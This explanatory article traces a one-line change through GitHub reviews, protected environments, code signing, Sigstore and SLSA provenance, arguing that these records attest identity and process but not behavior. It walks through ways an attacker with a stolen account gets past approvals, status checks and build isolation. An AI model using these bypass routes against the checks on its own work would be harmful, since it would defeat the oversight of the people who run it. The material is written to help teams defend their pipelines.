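# Protected deployment pipelines and why signed builds do not attest behavior

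## How does a code change reach production?

A deployment pipeline is the automated sequence that tests, builds, signs and deploys a change to a program. It ends in production, the computers that run the program for its users. Organizations that worry about this last step do not let developers copy new code straight onto those computers. Before anyone installs the new version, a colleague must approve the change, tests must pass, a controlled service must build the program, and the program's cryptographic signature must be valid. A pipeline with these gates is called a protected pipeline.

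Each gate produces a record, which people later in the pipeline rely on because they cannot inspect everything themselves. Following one small change from start to finish is the easiest way to see what each record establishes.

### From edit to merge

Suppose a company writes a monitoring program. Once a minute the monitor contacts each server on its list, and if a server does not answer within 30 seconds, it reports that server as down. Dana, a developer, thinks 30 seconds is too long, so she changes one line of the source code from `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 5`. The process her change goes through is ordinary, and the details below come mostly from GitHub, a widely used service for hosting code.

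Dana works on a branch, a separate line of work inside the repository, which stores the program's files and their history. The repository's default branch holds the accepted version of the program. Microsoft's *Components of the GitHub flow* explains that changes made on a separate branch don't affect the default branch until someone merges them.

She saves her edit as a commit. In Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, a commit holds the author, the committer, the date, a log message and a complete snapshot of the files, according to O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts*. It also points to its parent, the commit before it. The author and committer can be different people. *The Git Object Model* shows an example from August 2007 in which Dave Watson corrected a misspelled word and Junio Hamano committed the correction about four hours later. Git takes these names from settings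 on the user's own machine and does not verify them, so on their own they are weak evidence of who did the work. The commit's identifier is more reliable because Git computes it from the commit's content. Gerrit's *Commit Object Structure* describes it as a 40-digit hexadecimal number. Because the content includes the parent's identifier, nobody can alter an old commit without changing the identifier of every commit that descends from it.

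Dana now pushes (uploads) her branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page her colleagues see. One tab has the description, discussion and reviews, and others list the commits and the results of automated checks. The "Files changed" tab shows the difference between the proposed and existing code, which for Dana's change is one line removed and one added. GitHub also prepares a simulated merge, which shows what the repository would look like if the merge happened at that moment. This is useful if somebody else has changed the default branch since Dana started.

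The push also triggers GitHub Actions, an automation service that follows instructions in workflow files, which are stored in the repository alongside the code. One workflow runs the monitor's test suite. A test starts a fake server that never answers and checks that the monitor reports it as down. The test passes, and the result appears on the pull request.

Omar, a colleague, reads the changed line and approves it. GitHub records his approval in the pull request's timeline under his account name. If the repository's rules require this approval, Omar is a required reviewer, and the change cannot merge until he or someone else with the same standing approves it. Dana then presses the merge button. GitHub joins her branch to the default branch, usually by adding a commit with two parents, called a merge commit, which records the merge.

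### From source code to a running program

The default branch now contains the new line as source code. A build turns that source code into an artifact, the file that people install and run. The standard account of this step is in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2. It defines levels for grading how well a project protects its source code and builds.

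In SLSA's model, a build begins when a person or an automated trigger starts it and supplies parameters. Here the merge is the trigger, and the parameters identify the company's repository and the new commit. The build platform's control plane, which runs outside the builds it manages, reads those parameters, fetches the first dependencies and prepares an environment. Dependencies are packages the program needs, many of them written by outside authors. The project's own build instructions then run in that environment, where they may fetch more dependencies, and produce the artifact. At SLSA's second build level and above, the control plane also issues provenance, a signed statement of which builder made the artifact, from which source and with which parameters.

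So the finished monitor contains much more than Dana's line and her colleagues' code, and things that no reviewer saw can enter during the build. The intruders who attacked SolarWinds, a real vendor of monitoring software, worked at this step.

After the build, a signing service attaches a digital signature to the artifact. The company then publishes the signed artifact to a registry, a public or private store from which others download software. Examples include npm for JavaScript packages and DockerHub for container images. The registry records the artifact's version number and the account that uploaded it.

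In the last step, a deployment job fetches the new version, checks its signature, installs it on the production machines and restarts the monitor, which then waits five seconds instead of thirty. The job needs secrets, such as the passwords and keys that give access to those machines. In the usual arrangement, shown in an example in GitHub's documentation, the job runs when the main branch changes and names `production` as its environment, which gives it access to that environment's secrets. If `production` is a protected environment, the job can't start or read the secrets until certain conditions are met, such as approval by a named person. The job's log records which version was deployed and when.

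### Hashes and signatures

Signing a build uses a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of almost any size and computes a short number of fixed length, called a digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies functions with digests of between 160 and 512 bits. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is a single line or an entire operating system.

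A crude version would be to add up the digits in a file. That sum would notice Dana's edit, since 30 adds up to 3 and 5 adds up to 5. But it would miss a change from 30 to 12, and anyone could find a hundred other changes that it misses. NIST calls its functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest, or work back from a digest to a message that produces it. Any change to the message gives a different digest with very high probability. (SHA-1, the oldest function on the 2012 list and the one behind Git's 40-digit identifiers, no longer meets that description in full: in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.)

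A digital signature shows where a file came from, which a digest alone cannot do because anyone can compute one. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a pair of keys. The signer creates signatures with the private key, which must be kept secret, and anyone can check them with the public key.

RSA, one of the three techniques the standard approves, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the artifact's digest is 4. To sign the artifact, the company raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which the company ships with the file. To check it, a customer raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides the result by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The customer also computes the digest of the downloaded file.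 The signature is valid if that digest is also 4.

Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so a key this small provides no security. Real RSA keys use a number of at least 2,048 bits instead, and nobody has published a practical way to factor such numbers on today's computers. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it.

Suppose someone tampers with the monitor after the company signed it and changes the 5 to a 4. In binary these are 101 and 100, so the tampered file differs from the original by a single bit, but its digest is a completely different number. The digest the customer recovers from the signature no longer matches the file's digest, and the check fails.

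NIST notes that the security of the system depends on the signer's private key staying secret. A thief who copies the company's key can produce signatures that no customer can tell from the company's own.

### Where an AI agent can act

In the process described so far, people do the thinking and fixed automation does the rest. An AI coding agent is a language model, unlike either of these, with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. Once a person or an event starts it, it continues through many such steps.

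Agents began by writing code changes, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical agent. Given a complaint that the monitor is slow to notice dead servers, Copilot cloud agent could search the repository, plan a fix, edit the timeout on a new branch, run the tests in a temporary environment, write the commit message, push the branch and open the pull request. A team can also set the agent to run on a schedule or whenever somebody files an issue, so no person has to ask each time. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and each task is limited to one repository, one branch and one pull request. Because workflows can have access to secrets, those on the agent's pull request wait by default until a person approves them, but a team can configure the agent so that they start without approval.

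Agents can also review code. Copilot code review reads pull requests and comments on them, and in August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests that bots write, including those from Copilot cloud agent. Its reviews were only advisory at that point. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that, from September 1, administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the number that a repository requires. The option is off by default and in public preview. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and Copilot's approval lapses if someone pushes new commits, as a person's would.

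The remaining role for an agent is to operate the pipeline. In the GitHub Copilot app, Agent Merge has an agent read a pull request, fix whatever is blocking it, including failed checks and reviewers' comments, and merge it "as soon as GitHub allows", according to GitHub's documentation. Agents can also run inside the pipeline. With Agentic Workflows, another public preview, a team writes instructions in plain English and an agent such as Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini carries them out as a GitHub Actions job. GitHub gives these agents read-only access by default, keeps secrets out of their environment and limits them to the kinds of output the team declared in advance, such as opening an issue or a pull request. These limits are part of Agentic Workflows. If a team instead starts an agent directly from an ordinary workflow, which GitHub also describes as an option, the agent's access depends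 on the permissions the team gave that workflow.

An agent could therefore replace Dana, Omar, or whoever presses the merge button. The records would have the same form, with a bot's account instead of a person's.

### Identity, integrity, process and behavior

The records along the pipeline support different kinds of claim. Identity claims concern who acted, such as whose account approved the change or whose key made the signature. Integrity claims, in the narrow sense, are that the file on the production server is byte-for-byte the file the company signed. Process claims concern whether the required steps took place, such as approval before the merge. Writers do not always separate these claims. SLSA, for example, uses "source integrity" to mean that the code is unmodified, reflects the producer's intent and went through the expected processes.

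Behavior is what the program does when it runs, across all the inputs and conditions it may meet. Suppose one of the servers on the monitor's list backs up its database at three every morning and needs eight seconds to answer during the backup. The monitor treated that server as healthy under the old setting, but under the new one it reports the server as down every night and wakes an engineer unnecessarily. This happens even though Dana wrote the change, Omar approved it, and the deployed bytes match the signature.

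| Gate or record | What it establishes about Dana's change | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier | The files and their history match this identifier | Integrity |
| Automated checks | The tests ran, and the monitor passed the cases in them | Process, and behavior in those cases only |
| Review approval | Omar's account approved the change | Identity and process |
| Merge rule | The change had the approvals and test results that the repository requires | Process |
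| Build provenance | A particular build platform made this artifact from this commit with these parameters | Identity and process |
| Code signature | Someone with the company's private key signed exactly these bytes | Identity and integrity |
| Registry entry | An account with publishing rights uploaded this version | Identity |
| Deployment approval | A person with the authority to do so released this version to production | Identity and process |

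Two of these gates, the test suite and Omar's review, do bear on behavior. The test suite ran the monitor against a server that never answers, but no test covered a server that answers after eight seconds. Omar's approval looks the same whether he thought hard about slow servers or only glanced at the one-line change.

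## What do required reviewers and protected environments enforce?

GitHub uses the word "approve" for two different acts. Omar approved Dana's change before it merged, which let the new line into the default branch. Later, someone may have to approve the deployment job, which lets that job read the production passwords and install the new version. GitHub has different rules about who can give each approval and records the two separately, although it uses the name "required reviewers" for both.

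A team needs both merge rules and conditions on its environments because, by default, anyone with write access to a repository can trigger workflows without merging anything. A workflow runs from the file in the commit that triggered it, as GitHub (2026) explained in June when it announced a preview of tighter controls. If a thief gets into Dana's account, he can push a new branch whose workflow file contains a job that names `production` as its environment and sends him the passwords. The merge rules don't apply because he hasn't changed the default branch. The conditions on the `production` environment can stop him, and so can the June preview if an administrator has used it to list which accounts and events may start workflows.

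### Approval before a merge

An administrator protects a branch with either a branch protection rule or a ruleset, the newer mechanism, which GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) recommends. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a branch protection rule by default stops people from deleting the branch or force pushing to it (overwriting its history). The team has to switch on any other protections. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that requiring a pull request doesn't necessarily mean anyone has to approve it. To require review, the team also sets a number of required approvals, and only approvals from people with write access count.

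A CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of a repository to people or teams, and a rule can require a code owner's approval for any change to those parts. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter option for rulesets. A company could, for example, require two approvals from its security team for any change to the authentication files. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams and require up to 10 approvals from each.

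A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. But if the reviewer isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the blocking review, unless the team has restricted who may do so. Rulesets have offered that restriction since July 2026.

Required status checks, such as the monitor's test suite, can also be satisfied without the tests passing. GitHub accepts a check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" as well as one that succeeds. Any person or integration with write access can also set the state of any check, so a thief with Dana's account could report a pass for tests that never ran. The team can prevent this by naming the one app whose results count.

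By default, a branch protection rule doesn't apply to the repository's administrators or to anyone with a custom role that includes permission to bypass it, but a team can turn this exemption off. Rulesets instead have an explicit bypass list, which can include roles, teams and apps. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes a limited form of bypass in which the exempt person must still open a pull request, so the pull request and the audit log both record the change. Even if the bypass list is empty, anyone with administrator access can edit or delete the ruleset, merge a change and then restore the ruleset.

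### Edits after approval

Suppose the repository requires one approval. At 10:00 Dana pushes her timeout change as commit A, and at 10:20 Omar approves it. At 10:30 the thief uses Dana's account to push commit B to the same branch. Commit B adds a line that sends the company's list of servers to an outside address. At 10:31 the thief presses the merge button.

Under the default settings, the merge succeeds because the pull request has the one approval it needs, from Omar, who has never seen the new line. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, warns of this "just-in-time attack". Omar's review is still recorded against commit A, so anyone who compared that commit with what merged would notice the difference, but nobody has to.

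A setting called stale-approval dismissal fixes this. When it is on, GitHub stores the diff (the set of changed lines) that Omar approved at 10:20. Commit B changes the diff, so GitHub dismisses his approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again, which gives Omar a chance to see the extra line.

Approvals can also lapse when nobody has edited the pull request, for example because a colleague merged a related change that altered the diff. Collecting them again is slow if a change needs many reviewers. As a compromise, GitHub can keep earlier approvals valid but require approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub recommends dismissing earlier approvals if a team worries about people adding unapproved content to approved pull requests.

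The compromise is stronger in one respect. GitHub doesn't let Dana approve her own pull request, but Omar isn't its author, so he can push a commit to Dana's branch and then approve the pull request. His approval isn't stale because it is newer than his commit, so his code merges without anyone else agreeing to it. The rule about the latest push prevents this. In the table below, Priya is another colleague with write access.

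| What happens | Neither setting | Stale dismissal only | Latest-push rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval needed: Omar approves, Dana's account pushes again, nobody re-approves | Can merge | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| One approval needed: Omar pushes to Dana's branch, then approves | Can merge | Can merge | Blocked | Blocked |
| Two approvals needed: Omar and Priya approve, Dana's account pushes again, only Omar re-approves | Can merge | Blocked | Can merge | Blocked |

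GitHub used to combine approvals from different pull requests, so a change could merge into a branch with required reviews even if no single pull request for it had the approval it needed. GitHub announced the fix in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

### Approval before a deployment

Once Dana's line is in the default branch, the deployment job starts with `production` as its environment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists the conditions a team can attach to that environment.

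A team can name up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and the job proceeds when any one of them approves. A longer list therefore makes approval easier to get. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a release manager who cannot approve code can still approve a deployment.

By default, a reviewer can approve a deployment she started. In October 2023, GitHub announced an *Actions* option to forbid this. GitHub's documentation says the option ensures that more than one person reviews every deployment, but it only requires approval from one person other than the one who started it. A reviewer can therefore still approve the deployment of her own code if someone else started it. For example, if Omar merges Dana's pull request, the run starts under his account, and Dana can approve the deployment if she is a required reviewer.

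A wait timer delays the job by one minute to 30 days. The delay gives people time to notice a problem and cancel, but the timer doesn't check anything itself.

Branch limits control which branches and tags can deploy. If only `main` can deploy to `production`, the job on the thief's new branch fails this condition and never gets the passwords. The team can list permitted branches and tags by name or choose "Protected branches only". But if the repository has no branch protection rules, the second option lets every branch deploy.

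For workflows triggered by a pull request, GitHub used to check the environment's branch limit against the pull request's own branch, whose name the contributor chooses. Since December 8, 2025, it has checked the limit against the reference that the workflow runs on, to prevent unintended access to secrets (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

A team can also let an outside service, such as the monitoring service Datadog, approve or reject deployments automatically. This feature is in public preview.

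Once a required reviewer approves and any other conditions pass, the job can read all of the environment's secrets. The reviewer can't approve access to only some of them, and GitHub doesn't ask for approval again when the job uses them. Any malicious code in the approved job can therefore read the production secrets. GitHub warns that jobs run on a company's own machines don't run in an isolated container, so the company should protect environment secrets as carefully as any others.

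By default, administrators can bypass all of these conditions. GitHub (2023) introduced the bypass as a "break glass" measure for emergencies. To use it, an administrator selects the environments, enters a reason and confirms the deployment. A team can turn the bypass off for an environment.

On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers are available only for public repositories. A company with private repositories on the Team plan can limit which branches deploy, but it can't require a person's approval before deployment.

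GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes how an approver opens the workflow run, clicks "Review deployments", selects one or more environments, optionally leaves a comment, and clicks "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". She can open the diff, the test results or the artifact before approving, but these steps don't require it.

GitHub's *Workflow runs* shows a sample entry from a run's review history. The entry contains only the decision, the environment, the reviewer's account and a comment, "Ship it!" It has no commit identifier of its own, so anyone who wants to know which code the reviewer released must look it up in the record of the run.

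### SLSA's Source Track

GitHub's settings are choices that each team makes for itself, and a customer usually can't see them. SLSA's *Source*, the part of version 1.2 that covers source code, defines four levels that a project can claim for a branch and that outsiders can check:

- **Level 1:** the project uses a version control system, so each revision has a fixed identifier.
- **Level 2:** the branch's history is complete and nobody can rewrite it. For each new revision the hosting platform also issues source provenance, a record made at the time of who changed what and which controls applied.
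- **Level 3:** the platform continuously enforces the organization's own technical controls on the branch. The organization decides what these are, for example that every change must pass the tests, and must document what they mean.
- **Level 4:** two trusted persons must agree to every change.

A claim covers a branch from a particular revision onward and implies nothing about earlier ones. If the company turns a control off for an afternoon and a change enters the branch in that time, the company has to start again from a new revision. Customers don't have to work through all the provenance themselves, because the platform also issues a signed summary of the level each revision meets. (The specification's list of values for that summary stops at level 3, which looks like an oversight.)

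SLSA reported during drafting that the community had put off two-party review because members couldn't agree on including it. The drafters brought it back because they considered it the strongest control against many of the ways an attacker could modify source code. They made it the highest level because a project with a single maintainer has nobody to give the second approval.

The level 4 rule is that two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Either of these pairs is enough:

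- the person who uploaded the change and a reviewer, if they are two different trusted persons
- two different reviewers who are both trusted persons

Omar's approval is enough when Dana proposes the change, because both are trusted. If a stranger proposes the same change to a public repository, Priya has to approve it too. But a GitHub repository that requires one approval will accept Omar's alone, whoever wrote the change, so a public project that wants to meet SLSA level 4 must require two approvals or check separately who uploaded each change. SLSA also lets an organization exempt a trusted robot, meaning automation whose identity and code no single person can influence.

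The two people must agree to the final revision. Otherwise anyone could submit a harmless draft, get it approved and then replace the draft with something else, as the thief did with commit B. If reviewers ask for edits, somebody has to review those too.

An approval also holds for only one context, such as one branch of one repository, because the same line can do different things in another. Suppose the company maintains an old version of the monitor on another branch, and that version counts its timeout in milliseconds. There, `timeout = 5` would give each server five milliseconds to answer, and the monitor would report almost all of them as down. Omar's approval for the default branch doesn't show that he considered this. SLSA does allow well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from the main one.

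SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. It explains that this wording is partly meant to spare reviewers arguments over variable names. But the false alarm during the nightly backup is a reliability problem rather than a security problem, so Dana and Omar could follow the recommendation fully and still miss it.

### What an approval proves

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* shows that the record of a merge approval contains the reviewer's account, the state `APPROVED`, the time and a commit identifier. Nobody can delete a submitted review, but someone with the right permission can dismiss it. Together with the repository's settings, the record proves that an authenticated account clicked approve on an identified revision under the rules in force at the time.

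Omar may not have approved the change himself, because the record would be the same if someone else had signed in to his account or a program had submitted the review through GitHub's API with his credentials. The approved revision may also differ from the one that merged. The API records the pull request's latest commit by default, but the caller can name another, and more commits can be added after the review. The record doesn't include how long Omar looked at the change or which files he opened, and people sometimes approve changes they haven't read.

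The record doesn't include the rules, so it looks the same whether the repository required Omar's approval or would have merged the change without it. To show that the requirement applied that day and that no administrator bypassed it, the company needs its audit log or, at SLSA Source Level 3 and above, the provenance that the platform issued when the change merged.

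## What do code signatures and build provenance prove?

A customer who downloads the monitor can't see Omar's approval or the company's branch rules. She gets a file, which may come with two kinds of signed evidence. The company signs the file to show who released it. The build platform signs provenance, a record of how it made the file.

### Code signing step by step

Version 2.4 of the monitor is the first release with Dana's five-second timeout. The company's signing service signs the file's digest with the company's private key and attaches a certificate and a timestamp.

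The customer needs the certificate because anyone can create a public key and claim that it belongs to the company. A certificate authority checks the company's identity, for instance against business registration records, and signs a statement that the public key belongs to the company until a certain date. The customer's operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities.

The timestamp matters once the certificate has expired. Suppose the certificate expires in March 2027 and the customer installs version 2.4 in June. She needs to know whether the company signed the file before March or somebody found the old key and used it afterwards. To let her check, the company sends a digest of its signature to a timestamp authority when it signs the file. The authority adds the current time and signs the two together, which shows that the signature existed by that time.

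When the customer opens the installer, her computer checks the signature against the file, using the public key in the certificate. It then confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate and hasn't revoked it, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's dates. If these checks pass, she sees the company's name as the publisher.

If the company learns on May 20 that a thief copied its signing key on May 3, it can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate as of May 3. Computers that check for revocation will then reject signatures timestamped after that date and still accept earlier ones. The company has to get a new key and re-sign anything it released after May 3. But the thief's signatures will have passed every check until May 20, and many programs will still accept the certificate if they can't reach the revocation service.

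Checking that a file has a valid signature isn't enough without also checking what the signature covers. VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts*, a guide from a software consultancy, recommends signing a digest and then verifying both the digest and the intended signer. A name such as `stable` is a poor thing to sign because someone can later point it at a different file.

### Signing with a temporary key

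A key that lasts for years gives thieves years to steal it. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets a build job use a new key for each signature and then throw it away. Following Sigstore's documentation, the monitor's release would go like this:

1. The build job creates a key pair in memory.
2. It gets an identity token from GitHub. The token uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol that also lets people sign in to one website with their account on another. It contains GitHub's signed statement that the job is running the workflow `release.yml` from the `main` branch of the company's repository.
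3. The job sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the workflow's identity to the temporary key. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The job signs the artifact's digest and discards the private key.
5. The job sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, which records them with a signed timestamp.

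Build jobs on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions, can also sign this way since Fulcio began accepting their tokens, as Amihod (2025) announced.

The customer checks the signature as before and uses the log's timestamp to confirm that the job signed within the ten minutes. Revocation is largely unnecessary because the key is gone before anyone is likely to try to steal it.

Rekor's log is designed to expose changes to old entries. Rekor computes a digest of each entry, hashes those digests in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one digest is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and Rekor periodically signs the final digest along with the time. Changing an old entry would change the final digest, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy of that digest could detect the change. Checking that an entry is in the log takes little computation. With a million entries, the customer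 needs only about 20 other digests to recompute the final one.

She also has to check whose identity is in the certificate. Anyone with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a thief can put a valid Sigstore signature on a tampered monitor, but the certificate will contain his identity. *SLSA verification*, from the open-source Janssen Project, requires users to confirm that the certificate names the project's own `build-packages` workflow, running on a release tag, and that the token came from GitHub Actions.

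Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but the company still has to protect its accounts and workflows. If the thief can run his own code inside `release.yml`, GitHub issues that job a genuine token and Fulcio issues it a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* describes detection as the defense against a compromised identity. Fulcio publishes every certificate in another public log, where the company can look for certificates it didn't request. But Fulcio doesn't monitor that log for the company, and the thief's certificate would look like any other from the release workflow.

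### What provenance records

A company's signature shows that it released a file but not which source code went into it. Provenance adds that information. SLSA recommends writing it as an in-toto attestation, a general format for signed statements about software. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, documentation from a security vendor, describes an outer envelope with one or more signatures and a statement inside it. The statement links the artifacts (the subject) to information about them (the predicate) and names the predicate's type. A test report could use the same envelope with a different predicate.

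Here is a simplified provenance record for version 2.4, with made-up digests:

```
subject              monitor-2.4.tar.gz, SHA-256 9c1e...44b0
build type           GitHub Actions workflow
external parameters
    repository       github.com/example-co/monitor
    branch           main
    workflow         release.yml
dependencies         the repository at commit 7d3f...a912
builder              GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own machines
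signed by            GitHub Actions
```

The subject identifies the file by its digest. The build type tells the customer how to interpret the parameters below it.

External parameters are the inputs that someone outside the build platform can choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the customer has to check them. A record can also contain internal parameters, which the platform sets. The customer doesn't need to check those, because anyone who relies on the record already trusts the platform.

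The source code appears among the dependencies because the build fetches it like any other input. The dependency list can be incomplete even at the highest build level. If the monitor's build script downloads a library during the build, that library may be missing from the record.

The builder field represents everything the customer must trust to run the build faithfully, including the platform's hardware and staff. The record has no field for the publisher's name, so SignPath, a code-signing vendor, advises customers of commercial software to identify the publisher by the code signature. Users of an open-source project can check that the repository is the expected one.

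### The Build levels

A provenance record is stronger evidence when it is harder to forge. SLSA grades this difficulty with four Build levels. Separate Source levels cover reviews and branch history.

| Build level | Requirement | Threat it addresses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Anything |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository | Write a false record |
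| 2 | A hosted platform generates the provenance and signs it | Tampering after the build | Tamper during the build, perhaps easily |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from its signing key | Tampering during the build | Corrupt the source, the dependencies or the platform itself |

Level 2 requires the platform to have some control that stops its users from altering provenance, but sets no minimum strength for that control. The aim is to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired for a deliberate forgery. Level 3 is meant to hold against most determined attackers, and has five rules about isolation:

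- A build can't read the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance.
- Builds that run at the same time can't affect each other.
- A build can't leave anything behind that affects a later one, so each starts in a fresh environment.
- A build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- The platform can't let anyone influence a build remotely unless the provenance lists that influence as an external parameter.

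The third rule stops an attack that the provenance record doesn't show. Suppose the company's builds run one after another on the same machine. The thief starts a build from his own branch, and it replaces `make`, a tool that the monitor's build uses, with a copy that adds a backdoor to whatever it builds. When the official build later runs on that machine, its provenance truthfully lists the expected repository, branch and workflow, but the file has a backdoor. At level 3, the official build would have started on a clean machine with the original `make`.

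The cache rule blocks a similar attack. Platforms often save compiled pieces of a program so that later builds can reuse them. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker compiles a source file with a setting that replaces the check on a user's login with `true`. The platform labels the saved piece by its source file alone, so the next official build reuses the version that lets everyone in.

Even at level 3, the build's own steps may report the digest of the finished file without the platform checking it. SLSA argues that this is harmless. Suppose the thief runs a build in his own repository and falsely claims that it produced the genuine monitor. The record still names his repository, so the customer rejects it. The claim could even have been true, since a build can output the genuine file just by copying it.

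Level 3 also doesn't stop a company from running a careless build. If the monitor's build script downloads and runs a program from an untrusted website, the platform will still isolate the build properly and sign accurate provenance for the result.

### Verifying the record

To use the record, the customer needs known values to compare it with, which SLSA calls expectations. For the monitor, the customer expects that GitHub Actions built the file on GitHub's own machines, from the `main` branch of `github.com/example-co/monitor`, by running `release.yml` with no other parameters.

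Her verification tool then makes six checks. They follow the verification guidance in SLSA's *Build* pages, but treat the repository and branch separately from the other external parameters.

| Check | What the tool does | An attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verifies the record with a trusted platform's public key | The thief builds a malicious version from his own repository, then edits the record to name the company's |
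| Digest | Computes the file's digest and compares it with the subject | The thief adds a backdoor to the genuine file and uploads it with its original record |
| Builder | Confirms that this key may sign for this builder, and how far to trust that builder | The thief uses a poorly isolated platform, tampers with the build there, and gets a record with that platform's valid signature |
| Repository | Compares it with the expected repository | The thief copies the repository, adds a backdoor, and builds the copy on GitHub Actions |
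| Branch | Confirms that the source came from `main` | The thief builds from a new branch of the official repository that nobody has reviewed |
| Parameters | Confirms that the workflow is `release.yml` and rejects any input it doesn't recognize | The thief runs `debug.yml`, which builds the monitor with its password check turned off |

In the last attack, the first five checks pass. The platform signed the record, the digest matches, and the code came from the official branch. Only the workflow name is wrong, so a tool that skipped this field would accept the file.

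Version 2.4 passes all six. So if the customer trusts GitHub, she knows that the company's usual release workflow produced the file from code on its main branch.

Now suppose the thief's commit B merges after Omar's approval, as GitHub's default settings allow. The company releases version 2.4.1 from the main branch as usual. Its record differs from the first one in only two lines:

```
subject              monitor-2.4.1.tar.gz, SHA-256 e07b...12c5
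dependencies         the repository at commit b58e...03fd
```

GitHub Actions signed this record, and the digest in it matches the file. The builder, repository, branch and workflow are also as expected. The customer installs version 2.4.1, and it sends her list of servers to the thief.

Making these six checks stricter would not catch the malicious line, because the customer can set expectations only for values that stay the same from one release to the next, such as the repository and the workflow. The malicious line alters the file's digest and the source commit, but both are supposed to change with every release, so she has no expected value for either.

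SLSA's guidance explicitly assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository and has no insider access to trusted systems. The thief with Dana's account can write to the repository, so that assumption doesn't hold. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and those versions had valid provenance.

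After the theft, investigators can still use the record for version 2.4.1 to identify the exact commit to read. If they find the malicious line, they can look for other releases that contain it.

### Who checks, and against what

According to SLSA, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it." Three parties can inspect it. A registry can check each package's provenance before accepting the package, which protects everyone who downloads from that registry. Customers can check it themselves, which also protects them if someone breaks into the registry and swaps the file after upload. An outside monitoring service can check packages continuously and publish the results, though this helps only if somebody acts on a failure.

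Whoever checks also has to get the expectations from somewhere. SLSA describes three options:

- **Trust on first use:** the tool accepts the first version it sees and raises an alert if a later version comes from, say, a different repository. If the first version was malicious, the tool learns the wrong values.
- **Set by the producer:** the company tells the registry which repository and workflow to expect.
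- **Defined in the source:** the package's name fixes its repository. The Go programming language works this way, since a Go package's name is the location of its source.

The second option gives the thief a new target, the company's entry in the registry. If he can edit it through Dana's account, he can add his own repository to the accepted list and then publish from that repository with accurate provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends requiring authorization for these edits, such as review by a second person.

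With provenance, a person who has upload rights to the registry by accident can't get a file past the checks unless the official build platform built it from the expected source. Skipping provenance and configuring the registry to accept uploads only from that platform might seem simpler, but according to SLSA, such configurations are almost impossible to get right and keep right. For example, someone gets access for an urgent fix, and nobody remembers to remove it.

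### Deployment checks at Google

A company can also check evidence when it starts a program. Google has done this for years on Borg, the internal system that runs its services. Google (2019) first publicly described the check, called Binary Authorization for Borg, and its main ideas later went into SLSA. Google was concerned about insider risk, the risk that an employee misuses access to user data or an attacker uses an employee's stolen credentials.

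Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, updated in 2024, describes how Google checks code before running it. Each service at Google has its own identity, which it uses to get data from other services, and its own policy on which code may run under that identity. When an engineer asks Borg to start a program, Borg's central controller checks the policy. If the program complies, the controller issues the certificate that the program needs to prove its identity. Otherwise, Borg won't start the program, even if the engineer has permission to deploy that service.

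The default policy requires provenance that traces the program back to its source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must also come from a specified place in Google's repository, where new code generally needs a colleague's review. The program's settings must go through the same process. At Google, Dana would therefore need a review to start the monitor with the option `--timeout=5`, even without changing the code.

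Changes to a policy need review too. At least once a day, Google compares running programs with the latest policies and notifies the owners of programs that no longer comply. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, and Google then notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service.

Services that don't handle sensitive data can also have looser policies or turn the check off. Google uses different controls for some machine-learning work and data analysis, where people change code too often to review each version before it runs. It often can't apply the same review to every change outsiders make to the open-source code it uses.

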